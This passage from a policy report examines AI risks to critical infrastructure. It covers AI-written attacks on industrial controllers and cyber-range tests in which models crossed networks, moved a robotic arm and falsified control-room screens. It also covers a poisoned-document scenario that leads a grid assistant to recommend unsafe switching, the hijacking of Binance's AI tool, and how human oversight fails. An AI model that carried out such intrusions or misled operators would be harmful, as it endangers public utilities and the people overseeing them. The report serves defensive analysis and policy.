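Dragos stresses that the intruders used well-known techniques. It has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it judges that current models add no new ways of attacking industrial equipment. These findings give some support to the view that existing safeguards are enough. But BlueDot Impact argues that much of the protection has come from the scarcity of skilled attackers. If so, a model that can do an industrial specialist's work removes part of that protection. Gambit found that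 the intruders still broke into several of the agencies by hand rather than with AI.

Dragos concludes that owners need to monitor activity inside their networks as well as put barriers around them. Dragos sells that kind of monitoring, but the Monterrey case supports the advice. A burst of failed logins is one of the easier warning signs to detect, and an owner who responded to it would not have to rely on the password alone.

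### Official warnings

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that unidentified attackers were using AI-written programs, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against industrial controllers in the United States. The sectors most affected included energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing. Some of the targeted controller models were made for safety systems.

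The agencies called this an active threat and thought the attackers were preparing for later disruption. The attackers were searching for poorly protected controllers, learning how to get into them, and reading and changing data on them. Changing data goes beyond reconnaissance, since the wrong change could stop a pump. The agencies listed outages, damaged equipment and safety incidents as possible consequences, but did not report any.

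Keeping controllers off the internet protected them from this campaign. It is less clear that any safeguard protected the exposed controllers. The attackers may have done no damage there only because they had not yet tried to. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, told Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, that the activity was the first half of a disruptive operation and that the second half would take little effort. Proctor's company sells security testing, so it benefits from alarm, but the agencies also expected disruption to follow. About two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian attackers. The agencies did not say who was behind the August campaign.

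On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). "Super Intelligence" here means AI, not a machine smarter than people. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order requires the term. The FBI said that attackers had run largely automated campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October, but it did not name any victims. The technical details concern websites, login systems and cloud services, and the attacks end in stolen data, so they are better evidence about office networks than about the equipment that runs pumps and turbines.

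In November, Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). The NCSC judged that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but had not created new kinds of attack, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

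This is probably the best official support for the premise that existing restrictions work against attackers who use AI. However, the agency was describing attackers who paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to others, and stronger models might do better. It was also describing what good practice could achieve, and many owners fall well short of that. For example, good practice includes taking controllers off the public internet, but scans still find large numbers of them there.

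### Tests on simulated industrial networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack before their abilities become common among criminals. It has models attack practice networks called cyber ranges. One of these, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. At first no model could finish it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both got stuck on the office computers before the control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

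The models had an easier task than a real intruder would, because AISI gave them initial access to the network and nobody was defending it. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

If the success rate was 30 per cent, an attacker making five independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. One of AI's main advantages over human attackers is that it can repeat attempts with little effort. But a defender who noticed the first attempt might close the route before the second, so the lack of defenders matters a lot here.

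AISI has since built harder ranges. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes one of them, Zero Energy, as the IT network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. The range does not model a power company, despite its name. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier office range, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

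GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the model's help with hacking. Again, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Zero Energy has no plant to damage, but it is relevant to industrial sites because office computers had stopped the earlier models in Cooling Tower. Speed also matters, because the intruders at the smaller Polish heating plant took 11 days to explore it, whereas a model that needs five hours could finish during one night shift.

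*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the AISI result. This suggests that the agency doesn't expect its November judgement to hold indefinitely, though it doesn't contradict that judgement, which was about the attacks people were already making.

Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested AI models on real industrial equipment in a mock factory at its Virginia laboratory. The factory has hundreds of devices, including controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. The testers told the models nothing about the network except its boundaries. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models achieved all eight goals. The models took control of the arm and moved it. They also changed what the control-room screens displayed, which would mislead operators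 as badly as the staff at Natanz were misled.

In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. That is less than the roughly 20 minutes operators should be given to respond to a single alarm, and with an alarm they at least know which part of the process has gone wrong.

Firewalls, network divisions and security software in the mock factory slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, though the models often found another way through. One controller initially rejected a command to stop, and on one run a setting on the equipment blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. The models also waited for human approval before causing any physical movement, but only because the rules of the test required it, and a real attacker would have no reason to include that step.

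Pogorelec notes that the models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done. But a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Dragos had reached much the same conclusion about Monterrey.

Frenos tested only how well AI models plan attacks. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the company gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and made 2,520 attempts to get a complete attack plan from them. Three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, but three others that Frenos considered at the frontier did so only 18 to 32 per cent of the time. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low-scoring models lacked the skill or refused to help. The company used a fairly simple setup and thinks better tools would have raised the scores.

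| Test | Target | Best result | Defenders and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Simulated industrial control system | 3 of 10 attempts | No defenders; model started inside the network |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Simulated office network | 12 of 12 attempts | No defenders; setup error helped the model |
| Booz Allen | Mock factory with real controllers | 8 of 8 goals | Security tools in place; human approval before movement |
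| Frenos | Attack plans only | About 90 per cent, for three models | No network to attack or defend |

An attacker may not have access to the models with the best results, because companies can refuse to serve suspicious customers. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. The gap was at the longer end on cyber ranges, where an open model from June 2026 performed about as well as a closed one from November 2025. If the gap is still seven months, an open model could match the May result on Cooling Tower around the end of 2026. AISI's tests without safeguards would then be fairly realistic, because people who run an open model themselves can often remove its refusals.

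A well-built barrier can still stop a strong AI model, at least for now. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, though not on industrial plants. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category. The tests are much weaker evidence of how a model would do when a trained team is also defending the target.

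### Persuading and deceiving staff

An intruder who is blocked by the equipment may try to persuade the people who are allowed to operate it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would be much better than trained humans at this kind of persuasion, but *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, gives some reason to think otherwise. It found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

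Donors gave away money, so the experiment measured more than opinions. But it is only weak evidence about control rooms. A donor breaks no rule and can give a small amount. A duty engineer at Wivenhoe who ordered the gates open in dry weather would break approved procedures, risk a career, and have to send the order through a supervisor who could see there was no flood.

Slow, hidden persuasion appears to be much weaker. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. People's views on economic policy are an imperfect guide to how firmly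 they follow safety rules, but the result makes it less likely that an attacker could use an everyday chatbot to gradually turn an operator against those rules.

Deception is a bigger concern, because it can work on employees who are loyal and careful. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with AI-generated imitations of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee had suspected fraud beforehand, but the call was convincing, and the company lost about US$25 million. Consulting colleagues is usually a good safeguard, but it failed here because the colleagues on the call were fake.

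The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved deceiving people. According to the exchange's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the attackers' months of preparation included sham job interviews. The attackers also hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, the interviews are evidence that attackers can reach a well-funded company through its people, but not that AI made this easier.

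Sham interviews could work on control-room staff too. They take place away from work, and employees who are looking for another job have good reason not to tell their supervisor. Nuclear plants require workers to report worrying behaviour in colleagues, but this rule is unlikely to help because colleagues would not see the interviews. The consequences could be more limited than at Binance, however. At a plant whose office and control networks are well separated, an intruder who gained access to an employee's office account would still have to cross into the control network.

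Many control rooms have routines for checking what people tell them, but some of these routines guard against mistakes rather than lies. American grid operators who receive a spoken instruction to change something on the grid must repeat it back, and the caller must confirm that they have it right. This catches a misheard number but not an impostor, who will confirm the false instruction. The operator could catch an impostor by hanging up and calling back on a number already on file.

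The best check against a forged forecast is a source the forger doesn't control, such as an upstream river gauge. Physical limits, such as relief valves, would still apply. None of the people in these experiments and frauds worked in a control room, so any estimate of how well such checks would work against AI rests largely on judgement.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Owners can also use AI. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used Claude to recreate attacks on a model water treatment plant so defenders could study them. According to Anthropic, the laboratory estimates this took three hours instead of several weeks.

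Booz Allen claims a larger benefit. Its separate study of 18 American and Chinese models found that defences designed against AI attackers cut their success by more than 95 per cent, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. The company sells products of this kind. Even if the figure is right, up to 1 in 20 of the attacks that would have succeeded still get through, and AI attackers can make many attempts.

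AI models sometimes refuse to help defenders, because a security engineer checking for weaknesses can look a lot like an intruder. In August 2026, after many defenders had complained of frequent refusals, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This helps a large power company more than it helps an operator with no security team.

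Flaws can also be hard to fix once they are found. An office computer can install an update overnight and restart, but updating a controller may mean stopping the process it runs. Sabin reports that many operators lack staff and money, and that testing and upgrading their systems can disrupt services that must keep running. Industrial equipment can also malfunction when it receives unexpected messages, so an owner's AI scan or a failed attack might cause a fault.

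*Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices that were reachable from the internet and found that fewer than 30 per cent moved to a repaired version within 60 days of a flaw becoming public. The study is old, and owners who leave devices exposed are probably slower than average. But even NERC's rules for the more important parts of the North American grid allow long delays. Owners must review new security updates at least every 35 days, and then have another 35 days to install each relevant update or write a plan to reduce the risk some other way. An owner can therefore leave an update uninstalled for up to 70 days, or longer with a plan, and still comply.

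Those deadlines made more sense when an expert needed weeks to turn a published flaw into a working attack. The August advisory says that AI has dramatically reduced the time and expertise required. If AI also helps researchers find many more flaws in industrial equipment, attackers could benefit first, because they can learn where to look from each public repair, which most owners will not yet have installed.

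Ordering owners to install every update immediately would risk outages. *Tech outages are piling up* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence blamed a November 2026 outage at the National Security Agency on the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. A town can go a day without some computer services much more easily than without water. For equipment that is hard to update, owners may get more protection from measures that work while the flaw remains, such as taking a controller off the internet, using a one-way link or fitting a float switch.

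Fast attacks also make it harder to leave the response to people. The FBI recommends that organisations set their systems to cancel stolen logins and isolate affected computers automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. This is sensible advice for an office, where a false alarm might disrupt someone's work for a morning, but at a waterworks, cutting the link between the control room and the pumps could itself interrupt the water supply. Before automating that decision, the owner needs to know which connections it can cut while keeping the water running.

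## AI that operators connect to their own systems

When an operator gives an AI access to a control system, the access controls meant to keep out intruders treat the AI as an authorised user. The remaining protection depends largely on what the operator lets the AI do. Some AI systems only read data, some advise staff, and a few act on equipment themselves.

### What operators have connected so far

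Operators most often use AI to read data. Machine-learning programs, which find patterns in past data, have forecast electricity demand for years, and Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that most AI in the energy sector has so far been used for forecasting. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, uses a Google tool to check applications from new power plants, according to Khan (2026) in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*. Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, expects AI to help plan outages and train operators, but says the company is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

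AI that advises has reached control rooms more recently. California's main grid operator, CAISO, receives many requests to take lines and power plants out of service for maintenance, and staff have to check each one. In 2025 it began testing a language model that compares new requests with old ones, flags anomalies and recommends next steps. The tool looks up procedures and past requests before it answers and refers to them, which makes invented answers less likely. Two CAISO managers, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that its suggestions will remain advisory. By 2026 CAISO was one of several organisations discussing field experience with such tools at an engineering conference, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by OATI, which supplies CAISO's tool.

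Other advisory tools work closer to real time. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes software that could recommend actions to operators during "critical moments". EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, presented an application for managing grid alarms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes a US government laboratory's alarm tool that runs on local computers. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is paying for more tools of this kind.

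AI that can act on these systems is rarer. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, found that the industry was still cautious about fully autonomous control of the grid. Its main success story is Entergy Louisiana, whose AI predicts which transformers are about to fail and has reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically. Stewart and colleagues don't say how many actions turned out to be wrong. They also describe systems that detect fire risk near power lines and can respond by cutting the power or adjusting protection settings.

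In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that an AI had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that experienced staff had operated by hand. The plant adopted it for regular use the following year. The equipment maker Xylem says a neural network cut the energy used for aeration at a sewage works in Cuxhaven, Germany, by about 30 per cent by calculating how much air the treatment tanks needed.

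These systems that take actions are mostly programs that do one job, whereas the language models mostly advise. But owners may not always choose which kind they get. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. Smaller utilities tend to buy finished products and have little power to demand changes to them. Stewart and colleagues add that many of these utilities adopted cloud services quickly, and probably AI too, because regulators watch them less closely.

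### A control-room assistant at three levels of access

Suppose a storm has knocked out a transmission line and a neighbouring line is now carrying close to its limit. An operator can relieve it by opening and closing circuit breakers elsewhere, so that some of the power takes another path. The control room has an AI assistant built on a language model. How far the existing safeguards constrain it depends on its access:

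| Safeguard | Reads data | Proposes switching for approval | Changes settings itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Slightly weakened | Weakened | Bypassed |
| Network separation | Inherited, given a one-way link | Weakened | Bypassed |
| Safety systems | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited only if the AI cannot change them |
| Human approval | Slightly weakened | Weakened | Bypassed |

At the lowest level, the assistant summarises copies of alarms and readings. If the copies leave the control network through a one-way link, nobody can use the assistant to send a command to a breaker, even after taking it over completely. The protection relays work as before, and a certified operator still makes every decision.

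However, the one-way link doesn't stop the operator from acting on the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant leaves an important alarm out of its summary, or repeats false information that somebody planted in a document it reads, the operator may open the wrong breaker. Keeping the original alarms on a separate screen helps if someone checks them. NERC's background checks also leave a gap, because they cover people with access to the control systems, and an engineer at the AI supplier could change what the summaries say without that access.

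An assistant with read-only access can also make other safeguards work better. At Buncefield, software could have warned the supervisors each time the gauge stuck by detecting that the tank's level reading was not changing while petrol was flowing in.

At the middle level, the assistant drafts a sequence of switching operations, and the control software carries it out when the operator presses a button. The certified operator's approval formally satisfies the vetting rules, but the plan came from a system that has passed no examination. If the command also runs under the operator's login, the plan will appear in the records as the operator's own. CISA and its partners recommend giving AI its own identity in the logs.

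Sending the approved plan into the control network also requires a two-way link, unless the operator retypes the plan at a separate terminal, which takes time in an emergency. A gateway that accepts only a short list of commands would be faster and would still block most of what a hijacked assistant might try.

Relays still protect the lines by disconnecting them, so a bad switching plan that overloads one line after another could black out a city even if every relay works correctly. One remedy is to test the plan on a simulation of the grid before anyone approves it. Stewart and colleagues describe hybrid designs of this kind, in which a neural network proposes an action and a check based on physical laws verifies it. Fatigue and persuasive explanations don't affect such a check, but a bad plan can still pass if the check relies on the same false measurements as the assistant.

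At the highest level, the assistant changes settings without asking, such as the voltage that a substation should maintain. Background checks and operator certification no longer cover the decision-maker. Network barriers let the command through because it comes from an authorised account over an approved connection. Staff can review the assistant's actions only afterwards. The speed of the Iberian collapse is the best argument for letting software act, but at that speed nobody could have corrected the software in time.

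The relays would still limit the damage if the assistant could change only voltage targets. If it could also change the relays' settings, one mistake could both cause the overload and disable the protection against it. The assistant would be a common cause of failure, like the intruder in the pressure-vessel example. Systems that adjust protection settings when fire risk is high can already make some of these changes.

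Limits on what can be done to a system can still constrain the AI if the equipment enforces them, even though rules about who may use the system no longer do. An owner could build a permitted range into each relay, so that even the worst setting the AI could choose would be tolerable. Google used a similar arrangement when it let an AI control the cooling in some of its data centres in 2018. The local control system checked each instruction against limits that the site's operators had set, and staff could take back control at any time.

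### What nine security agencies advise

The most detailed official advice on such arrangements is guidance that nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published on 3 December 2025. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, mainly because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. They also note that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different responses.

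The agencies prefer that owners push data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the control network. The reading assistant fits this advice well. The agencies also tell owners to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice discourages the highest level of access but does not rule it out.

Much of the rest concerns what happens when the AI fails. Owners should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch. Staff should practise operating without the AI and learn to check its output against other sensors or what they can see and hear themselves. The Ukrainian crews who restored power by hand in 2015 had these skills, which staff can easily lose after years of relying on software. New York has since audited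 its utilities' use of AI and cited risk in their "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

The guidance is voluntary, as its disclaimer states. A large power company could follow most of it, but it would be hard for a small waterworks, which might have nobody to negotiate contract terms with an AI supplier or test a model on spare equipment.

### What it would take to trust AI with control

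AI models have improved a great deal since December 2025, so the agencies' concern about reliability may weaken. David Dalrymple, who runs an AI safety research programme for the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues that good test results would still not be enough, because tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a grid may face, such as a transformer overheating in a heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes the benefits of AI control, which could react to faults in milliseconds and let grids run with less expensive backup. Britain's grid operator was spending more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand.

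If an AI handles *n* independent test emergencies without a failure, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. It therefore takes about 300 such tests to show a rate below 1 in 100, the upper limit for SIL 2, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the limit for SIL 3. A simulator could run that many in a day, but the result holds only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones, and only for the version of the model tested. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety functions at SIL 2 and above.

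Dalrymple proposes using powerful AI to build narrower systems that come with a mathematical proof. Engineers would write equations for how the grid behaves and for requirements such as "never let the voltage fall below this level". The AI would have to prove that its actions would keep the grid within those limits, and a separate program would check the proof. Once the system was running, monitors would check whether the real grid still matched the equations.

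That last condition seems to be the most important. AI has become much better at producing computer-checked proofs since Dalrymple wrote, but a proof about a grid applies to the real grid only if the description it starts from is accurate. In the Iberian blackout, some generators disconnected at voltages they were required to withstand. A proof that assumed they met this requirement would have been valid but would not have prevented the collapse. Monitors might have detected the mismatch, but by then the voltage was already rising.

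### Binding rules

Stewart and colleagues report no widespread regulation of AI in the American electricity sector and expect standards to lag behind adoption. Older rules still apply to some of what an AI does. NERC requires owners of high- and medium-impact systems to authorise and record changes to the software on them, so weekly updates to a supplier's AI model would trigger that process each time. *AI in the Control Room*, by the training company HSI, points out that these standards were not written with frequently updated AI in mind.

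US regulations are stricter for nuclear plants. At existing reactors, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls, and other equipment that could change the reactor's power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Read literally, these rules would bar an AI from changing the reactor's power without a human's involvement.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of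 the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems.

Under that description, an AI that set the limits on protection relays would probably count as high-risk. An assistant that summarised alarms might not, especially since the Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks. It is less clear whether an AI that decided how much each power station should generate would count. It could do more damage than either, but a grid can't function without somebody making that decision, so the AI might not fit the preamble's description of a safety component.

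The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, design it to keep logs, and ensure that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act also requires suppliers to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

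None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that June. Gardhouse and colleagues give two new dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure, and the later one covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. As adopted, the Act exempts most systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A utility that installs an AI system in 2027 might therefore never have to meet these duties for that system.

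Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the oversight duties suit AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after installation and that a person can meaningfully supervise it. Both assumptions are less reliable for an agent that chooses its own steps.

### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

The agencies and the EU both rely heavily on human oversight. Researchers have tested such oversight in controlled experiments, but mostly with doctors rather than control-room staff.

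In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, one of the most recent studies, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, but for one group the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Despite their training, the doctors in that group scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

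Explanations may not help much either. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 American clinicians, who correctly diagnosed 73 per cent of cases on their own. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when the model also showed the basis for its conclusion. The difference between those two losses could be due to chance. This matters because the nine agencies recommend explainable AI to help operators check its output, although they admit that it may not be adequate for industrial control.

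Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced group classified 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Some of the scans with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to classify, so the suggestions may not explain the whole drop.

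Older studies support the same conclusion. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, pooled several medical studies and found that wrong advice from a computer made people 26 per cent more likely to make a wrong decision than if they had no advice. In a simulated flying task closer to control-room work, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some students an aid that pointed out events they had to respond to. When the aid missed an event, those students responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid, though both groups had accurate instruments in front of them.

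*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but left people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. That same step separates the reading assistant from the one that proposes switching.

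These results don't translate directly into a failure rate for grid operators, who work in teams and can test a plan on a simulator. The experiments also contained far more errors than a useful assistant would make. Real operators could be worse at catching errors, because after approving many good plans they would have little reason to expect a bad one.

Suppose the assistant proposes 20 switching plans a day and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. That is about seven dangerous plans a year. Operators who catch 90 per cent of them would approve one roughly every 16 months, while those who catch half would approve one every 100 days. If a better model made a tenth as many mistakes, even operators who catch half would approve only one dangerous plan every two or three years.

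A more reliable assistant can reduce accidental harm even if people check it less carefully. Its reliability doesn't protect against an intruder who takes over the assistant, because the intruder decides how often it proposes something dangerous. Protection then depends only on the operators' ability to catch a bad plan, which years of good advice may have weakened.

Owners could measure how well operators notice bad switching plans by inserting some among the assistant's suggestions, as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test baggage screeners. The software would have to block any of these plans that an operator approved. Asking operators to sketch their own plan before they see the assistant's would also make their approval more independent, though it would give up some of the time saved.

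### Authority on paper and in practice

A review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists automation bias among several ways people could lose control of a critical system while formally remaining in charge. In the review, *SoK*, published in August, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) examine who determines the outcome when a system is under stress. Staff may trust the AI too much, or the AI may pursue its stated objective in a way they didn't intend, behave differently in conditions unlike those of its training, or act faster than anyone can approve or stop.

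They illustrate this with a grid assistant much like the one above. An attacker tampers with a document or update that the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it appears to follow procedure. Other tools may then reuse the false information, which makes the mistake harder to find and undo.

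The scenario is hypothetical, and the review is a qualitative synthesis. The researchers kept 226 sources and used their own judgement to sort them by theme, assigning 40 to the question of control. They say that such counts show how much has been written on a subject, not how often incidents happen. An owner can use the review to find points where authority could fail, but not to estimate how likely any of these failures is.

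For high-risk or irreversible actions, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the AI's authority is limited, visible and reversible, and people can take over. This closely resembles the nine agencies' advice, but the review cites that guidance, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### Treating AI as a possible insider

In the Binance theft, attackers hijacked one of the company's own AI tools. It is unclear whether the theft would have failed otherwise, but an AI assistant in a control room could pose the same danger. Anyone who hijacked it would gain whatever access its owner had given it, and could send commands from an account that the control system already recognizes.

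Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in October 2026 that companies treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. According to The Next Web, he also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task.

Several measures that nuclear plants use against human insiders could also apply to AI. The owner can limit what the AI's account may do, require a second approval for dangerous actions, and withdraw its access at once if it behaves oddly. Retesting the model after every update would take the place of periodic background checks. References, credit checks and the threat of losing a career have no equivalent for an AI.

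A second approval is also worth less if it comes from another copy of the same model, because the two copies would tend to make the same mistakes, just as two sensors from one manufacturer can share a defect. The problem can extend to other sites that depend on the same supplier. A person or a simpler program that uses different data would be a better second reviewer.

Stopping a model also takes planning. If the assistant has opened two of the four breakers in a switching sequence, halting it there could leave the grid in a worse state than finishing the sequence or never starting it. An automatic stop can do harm, as it did with the valves at Fukushima's reactor 1. For each task, the owner has to work out beforehand where it is safe to stop and how staff would restore the system from there.

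Some staff use AI tools without the owner's knowledge. An engineer might paste a network diagram into a public chatbot to help diagnose a fault. Thapa and colleagues call this unapproved use "shadow AI" and compare it to a persistent insider threat, because it can send sensitive operational data to outside companies without anyone tracking it. Banning it may encourage staff to hide it, and Thapa and colleagues recommend that owners provide approved tools with logging and access controls.

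Even when an AI tool is approved, an infrastructure owner can investigate what it did only if the owner has kept records. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

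## Nuclear weapons, where access is most restricted

Nuclear weapons have stricter access controls than any other critical system, so they offer the strongest support for the argument that existing safeguards already limit AI misuse. Governments keep most of the details secret, but the United States has made the outline of its own controls public.

### From the president to the launch crew

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Advisers may object, but neither they nor Congress can veto the order. The president uses a code to prove their identity to a military command centre, which sends an encoded message to the forces. At an underground missile post, two officers check the message against codes they already hold, and both must act together to launch. Normally a second crew at another post must also take part.

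The two-person rule also forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon during storage or maintenance. If 1 officer in 1,000 would be willing to launch without an order, and each officer's willingness is independent of their partner's, both would be willing in only one pair in a million. But a forged order that convinced one officer would probably convince the other, so the crew also has to authenticate any order.

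Many nuclear weapons have coded locks, called permissive action links, which keep them from working until someone enters a code that their guards do not hold. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for weapons based in Europe, where allied soldiers or a rogue officer might have seized one. The equipment itself enforces this rule, so an AI system would need the code, just as an intruder or a senior officer would.

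People who work with nuclear weapons must pass a vetting scheme called the Personnel Reliability Program. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment calls the principle behind it sound despite the programme's lapses. Panda wants to widen the programme as AI enters nuclear command systems, partly because some people have reportedly changed their behaviour after interacting with AI.

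There is no public record of an outsider getting a false launch order through these checks. The age and isolation of the systems may have helped, since the missile force used floppy disks until 2019. That protection could weaken as the United States modernises its arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists notes proposals to use commercial systems in the new command network.

### Six missiles from Minot

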